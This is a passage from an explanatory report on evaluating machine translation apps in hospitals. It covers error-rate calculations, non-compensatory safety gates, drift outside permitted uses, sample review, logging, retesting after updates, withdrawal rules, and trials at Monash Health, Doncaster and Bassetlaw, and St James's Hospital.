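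The women's answers would have been a poor basis for approving machine translation. A hospital that had asked only about satisfaction could have reported a respectable result, even though most of the women said they would prefer a human interpreter next time.

### Comparing the app with the alternative

Khoong recommends comparing the app with what patients would otherwise get, so a hospital has to know what help they get now. According to Imperial College London, staff at a London hospital trust often give families discharge information in English or through informal, unverified translation. Help can vary by time of day and language, so for a few weeks before launch, a hospital should record whether staff use an interpreter, a relative, gestures, someone's phone or nothing in each conversation.

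If the app does better than gestures at night but worse than interpreters during the day, the hospital could approve it for nights only, instead of averaging the two results and approving it for both.

Doing better than gestures isn't quite enough, though. A nurse who mimes an instruction knows that the patient may not have followed, and may look for an interpreter, but she has no reason to do so after a fluent mistranslation. The comparison should therefore include what staff did next as well as what the patient understood.

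After launch, the hospital should track the number of interpreter calls. If the desk used to make 20 calls a week and the hospital's total falls by 70 a week, staff elsewhere have probably started using the app instead of calling interpreters, who provide a better service.

### Calculation 1: how many error-free turns are enough

The earlier example of 300 clean translations, which still allowed an error rate of about 1%, follows from a general formula. If reviewers check n turns and find no critical error, the formula gives the highest rate, p, that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

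(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a hospital needs about

3 / 0.001 = 3,000 turns.

At two minutes a turn, that takes 100 hours of a bilingual reviewer's time for each language. If a hospital with ten languages tested 300 turns in each and reported 3,000 in total, it would have only the weaker bound of 1 in 100 for each language, and the pooled figure could hide a language in which translation is much worse than in the rest.

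The formula also assumes that the turns are independent. Twenty turns from one patient share an accent, a room and a subject, so they provide less information than single turns from 20 patients. If that halved the information in the sample, 3,000 clean turns would count as 1,500, and the upper bound would double to 1 in 500. Testers should prefer many short conversations with different speakers to a few long ones.

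A test that allows no errors will often reject good software. An app with a true critical error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the target rate, still has a 63% chance of making at least one critical error in 3,000 turns. With 10,000 turns, a hospital could allow up to four critical errors and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the same app would pass about three times in four. The hospital has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding turns until the result looks acceptable makes a bad app more likely to pass.

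### Calculation 2: from turns to conversations

An error rate that sounds low for one turn can be high for a whole conversation. If 1% of turns contain an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 40 turns is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

At Fairfield, midwives and patients used the app for an average of ten minutes per appointment, which might allow about 40 turns. At the same error rate per turn, a registration conversation of eight turns would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one error, which is another reason to keep the permitted uses short.

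To bring the chance of at least one error in a 40-turn conversation down to 1%, the app would need an error rate of about 1 in 4,000 turns. By the formula in the first calculation, a hospital would have to test about 12,000 turns in each language, without finding an error, to show that the app meets this rate. Few hospitals could run such a large test, and those that can't shouldn't approve long conversations based on a smaller one.

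### Safety gates

Suppose an app scores 98 out of 100 for translating directions, 97 for appointment times, 96 for names and 40 for patients' requests for a human interpreter. Its average is about 83, so it would meet a pass mark of 80 even though many patients who ask for an interpreter won't get one.

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes "non-compensatory safety gates" to prevent this. A system must pass every gate before it is used, however good its other results are. Evaluators define the intended use in advance, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. In Hussein's hypothetical example, the system misses a warning sign that a Somali-speaking patient describes after an operation. That failure could stop deployment even if the system's average performance was good.

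The proposal concerns spoken AI systems for health information in general, but it suits live translation well because it covers everything from recognising what the patient said to whether the patient can understand and act on the reply. Hussein deliberately sets no universal numerical thresholds and calls the framework untested. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals can use it or that patients do better when they do.

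For the registration desk, a hospital might set gates like these and apply them to each language separately:

| Gate | The app passes if |
|---|---|
| Critical errors | Reviewers find no more than four in 10,000 turns of permitted conversation |
| Stop conditions | Clerks stop the app in all 60 staged conversations where a patient mentions a symptom or asks for a person |
| Handover | An interpreter joins within two minutes in at least 19 of 20 test calls, including calls at night |
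| Tasks | Patients find the right place and write down the right appointment at least as often as with the present help |
| Privacy | The contract covers health data, and the app stores only what staff tell patients it stores |

The numbers are debatable. Even after sixty staged conversations without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. A small hospital may have to accept a smaller, weaker test of critical errors, in which case it should state what that test can show and permit less use of machine translation.

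Strict requirements for deployment could also leave speakers of rarer languages with neither an app nor an interpreter. When the app doesn't meet the requirements for a language, the hospital should put the money it would have spent on the app towards interpreters for that language. The emergency exception can still apply while the hospital looks for interpreters.

### Whether people complete their task

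The tasks gate tests whether the patient ended up in the right place at the right time. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) show in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* why a good translation score isn't enough to establish this. They had four language models translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation.

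In Arabic, readers of the model with the highest quality score, 81.0, counted the people in the text correctly 76.9% of the time. Another model scored 79.0, but its readers counted correctly 87.2% of the time. A typical error changed "her" to "his" halfway through, so that one architect seemed to be two people, although each sentence looked fine by itself. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of asylum applications that officials rejected after software turned "I" into "we", which made one person's application look like it was for several people.

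They also had seven AI agents play Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, with translation software carrying messages between players who used different languages. In 46 messages, "disarmament" became "armament". These reversals barely correlated with the translations' quality scores (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match), but games with more reversals also had more failed moves and more conflicts (correlations of 0.32 and 0.34). Because the players were AI agents and the translation models were fairly small, the experiment is weak evidence of how often patients would come to harm. It does suggest that a translation can score well even when it gets the word a decision depends on wrong.

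A hospital can run much simpler tests. In one, a volunteer hears directions through the app and walks to the department while a tester follows. In another, a volunteer hears an appointment time and marks it on a blank calendar. The volunteer should have to give the exact date and time, because someone choosing between two options would be right half the time by guessing.

People can also complete a task for reasons other than accurate translation. In the Diplomacy games, players coordinated better when software translated between English and German than when everyone used German, apparently because the translations were more formal. A patient may reach the X-ray department by following the signs rather than the translated directions. The hospital therefore needs to check the translations as well as the outcomes.

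### Staff who use other apps

Monitoring the approved app will miss much of the machine translation in a hospital. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) reports that a third of the professionals in the 2024 survey behind the grid of stakes and reliance had used machine translation at work, although NHS guidance for primary care advises against it. Some NHS trusts had said in response to freedom of information requests that they didn't use it. At least one trust acknowledged that staff occasionally used it against its recommendation.

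Among the people who had used machine translation at work, 68% said they had typically decided to use it themselves. Another 15% had joined in after the other person started using an app. About 77% had used a public website and 58% their own device, while only 9% had used a specialised tool from their employer. Of these users, 72% had never heard machine translation mentioned in workplace training. Most had used it with the public, and the most common purpose was speaking aloud to someone in the same room.

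Not all of these people were breaking a rule. The NHS guidance doesn't cover police officers or solicitors, and 15% of respondents said their employer recommended machine translation, though Vieira suspects some meant that their colleagues commonly used it. The respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, but they are still hard to reconcile with official statements that nobody uses machine translation.

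Use may be more frequent elsewhere. For *Automatic translation in public services*, İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026) surveyed 449 Finnish public employees in autumn 2025. About half said they used automatic translation at least once a week, compared with about 18% of users in the British survey. The Finnish researchers recruited largely through professional networks and reached many police officers and few health workers, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

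Some staff break the rules for defensible reasons. In *Translate*, Vieira quotes a dementia support worker who says "You are not really meant to use Google Translate" but uses it to calm very distressed patients. Without it, staff might have to restrain or sedate them. Repeating the ban doesn't give this worker another way to communicate with patients.

Blocking translation websites on hospital computers could make matters worse, because staff would turn to their own phones, where the hospital has no contract with the translation provider and no record of use. The hospital would probably achieve more by making the approved app and the interpreter line quicker to open than a browser. It can then survey staff anonymously about what they used last month and why. Interpreters can also ask patients how staff communicated with them before the interpreter joined.

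### Calculation 3: why drift dominates the risk

Even the approved app will sometimes end up in conversations that nobody approved. Suppose staff use it for 1,000 conversations. In 900 they stay within the permitted uses, with a 0.5% risk of a critical error in each conversation. The other 100 drift into symptoms, medicines or bills, where the risk is 10%. The expected numbers of errors are

Within scope: 900 × 0.005 = 4.5

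Outside scope: 100 × 0.10 = 10

Total: 14.5.

More than two-thirds of the errors occur in a tenth of the conversations. A hospital that had tested only the permitted uses would have expected five errors in 1,000 conversations, but nearly three times as many would have occurred.

Halving the error rate within scope would prevent about two errors. If clerks called an interpreter for half of the conversations that drift out of scope, as soon as they drifted, they could prevent up to five. Better training for clerks may therefore prevent more errors than a better translation model, and it is probably cheaper.

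### Reviewing a sample

Bilingual staff can estimate the real error rate by reviewing a random sample of conversations. They need the original audio as well as the transcripts, because they can't tell from a transcript alone that the software misheard the speaker. A clinician should then decide which errors were critical.

Random sampling is unbiased but inefficient. In the example above, 100 randomly chosen conversations would include about ten that drifted and only one or two critical errors. The hospital should therefore also review conversations that look suspicious, such as long ones, ones where the clerk repeated a question, and ones that ended in a handover. It has to count the problems in the two groups separately, because the suspicious conversations will make the app seem worse than it is.

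With only 20 Tigrinya conversations a month, reviewers can check all of them. But a year with no errors found would still cover only 240 conversations, so the upper bound on the error rate would be 3/240, or about 1 in 80. The evidence for rarer languages will always be weak, so the list of permitted uses in those languages should stay short.

The reviewers' judgement needs checking too. Fairfield's results depended heavily on one person who knew that the translations came from software. A hospital could have a second reviewer check one conversation in five, and mix in transcripts of human interpreting so that reviewers don't know whether a person or software did the translation.

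### What to log

A hospital can monitor machine translation without storing what anyone said by logging the time, language, app version, number of turns and whether staff switched to an interpreter. If registration conversations usually take eight turns and those at one desk start averaging 20, people there are probably discussing more than appointments.

Finding translation errors requires a record of the original words and their translations. Spulak advises courts to state in their policies how they will store inputs and outputs for human review, audits and grievances. But in a hospital, such records may contain an HIV diagnosis or a report of domestic violence, and keeping more of them increases what a leak would expose.

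Removing personal details before analysis, as Chow and colleagues did with Fairfield's transcripts, reduces the danger. But a registration desk uses the app largely to confirm names, addresses and dates of birth. If the hospital deletes those from the transcript, nobody can check whether the app translated them correctly. Reviewers would need to see the full record inside the hospital, and the hospital could remove the details before sharing anything with the vendor.

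A reasonable compromise is to record only a sample of conversations, with the patient's permission, and delete each recording after perhaps 60 days unless someone has complained. Sixty days may be too short for a patient who discovers a mistake at the next appointment. Patients who refuse recording may also have the most sensitive things to say, so the sample will probably contain too few conversations that drift into sensitive subjects.

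### Handling complaints

Complaints can reveal errors that sampling misses. According to Spulak, a court's grievance procedure must at least specify how people file a complaint and submit evidence, who decides it and on what information, what redress complainants can get, and how they learn the outcome. People must be able to use the procedure in the languages the app translates, without relying on the app.

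Redress for translation errors is easy to neglect. A tenant who missed a hearing because software translated "Tuesday" as "Thursday" needs a new hearing more than an apology, so the person who decides the complaint must have the authority to arrange one or be able to quickly reach someone who does.

An institution can also go a long time without hearing about translation errors. In 2023, the Chinese text on New York City's planning website suggested that the Chinese Communist Party helped make planning decisions, because Google Translate had misinterpreted "CPC", the abbreviation for the City Planning Commission. According to Vieira's book, a representative said that nobody they worked with had encountered such an issue before. A lack of reports may only mean that nobody on the staff can read the page. Clerks, interpreters and relatives should be able to report a suspected error without waiting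 for the patient to complain.

### Retesting after an update

A vendor can replace the translation model without changing the interface. Chow and colleagues expect such software to improve with continued training. It may well improve on average, but an update that improves Spanish translation can still make Somali translation worse.

The contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. To test it, the hospital can keep a set of recordings, play them to both versions and have reviewers check only the translations that changed. With 300 recordings, the hospital would have about a 95% chance of catching a new fault that affects 1% of turns. It should keep the recordings private so that the vendor can't tune the software to them, and it should add new ones from errors that staff report.

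Some vendors may update their systems without warning. Playing 20 of the recordings every week and comparing the translations with the previous week's would reveal many of these updates. Small differences in wording are normal, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

### When to withdraw the system

Before launch, while nobody depends on the app yet, managers should set the conditions for withdrawing it. One confirmed critical error should always lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the app has become less accurate. If the true rate of critical errors is the accepted maximum of 1 in 1,000 turns, reviewers who check 1,000 turns a month should expect to find one a month on average.

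A hospital could suspend machine translation for a language when reviewers find four or more errors in a month. At the accepted error rate, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the rule would trigger a suspension in about 99% of months. But if the rate only doubled, it would do so in about one month in seven, so reviewers should also total the results over several months.

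Other problems justify suspension without any counting:

- the app has seriously harmed someone, or the same dangerous mistranslation has occurred twice;
- the vendor has changed the model and the hospital hasn't retested it;
- staff can no longer reach an interpreter within the agreed time;
- the app has stored or shared conversations in ways that patients didn't agree to.

A named person should have the power to remove a language from the app's menu on the day a problem is found. If reviewers discover that the app has been translating "Tuesday" into Romanian as "Thursday" since an update, staff also need to find everyone who was given an appointment through the app in Romanian since then and call them with an interpreter. The basic log would give the dates, languages and app versions, which may be enough to find these patients even if nobody kept a transcript.

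### Three hospital projects

Hospitals in Australia, England and Ireland are trying out translation technology or preparing to. None of the three projects below appears to have published results as of early December 2026.

Monash Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Melbourne, is developing a live translation tool with Heidi, an Australian health AI company. An April poster by Jedwab, Plecic and Yap (2026), *Co-designing an AI-supported interpreting & translation application*, describes a plan to assess such an app's usability and accuracy in outpatient appointments. Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* describes a broader plan that covers consultations, inpatient care and other interactions, at first in ten common languages, and keeps interpreters for complex care and sensitive conversations. The trial had begun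 by 5 June, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*.

Doncaster and Bassetlaw, an NHS trust in northern England, is testing CardMedic, the phrase library that also connects staff to interpreters. Digital Health's *Doncaster and Bassetlaw pilots communication app for patients* reports that the trust started in October 2025 with four areas, including the emergency department and maternity services. In December it extended the app to the whole trust for a 12-month pilot. The trust's associate chief nurse said staff too often relied on gestures and mime to explain things like why they needed a urine sample.

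St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, according to Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters*. In July 2026 it was still looking for a supplier of technology for urgent needs and for short appointments in which staff ask quick questions about a patient's medical history.

| | Monash Health | Doncaster and Bassetlaw | St James's |
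|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Live translation | Professionally reviewed scripts, with access to interpreters | Not chosen when it asked for quotations |
| Stage | Trial under way by June 2026 | 12-month pilot from December 2025 | Quotations due by 22 July 2026 |
| What it plans to assess | Usability and accuracy, according to the April poster | Patient experience, staff confidence and quality of care | Ease of use, medical translation quality and data protection, as conditions of purchase |
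| Published results | None found | None found | None found |

Monash's trial could produce the most useful evidence on live translation, because it covers real consultations in ten languages. But using translation in a consultation is much riskier than using it at a registration desk, and the limits on its use depend on what each clinician considers "complex" or "sensitive". Heidi is also helping to evaluate its own product. The evidence would be more convincing if independent interpreters scored the conversations and Monash published the results for each language, including how many conversations staff handed over to human interpreters.

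Doncaster can compare the app with the gestures some staff were using. But patient experience and staff confidence can both improve without anyone checking what patients understood. The trust could ask a sample of patients, through an interpreter, what they thought the script meant.

St James's could cover much of its demand by testing only five languages. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up 6,595 of its interpreter assignments, or about 70%. Its plan to use machine translation for medical histories is more worrying, because an answer about allergies or past illness can affect treatment long after the appointment, and most lists of permitted uses reserve such questions for interpreters. A hospital still choosing a supplier can have each vendor translate recorded medical-history questions and answers before it compares prices.
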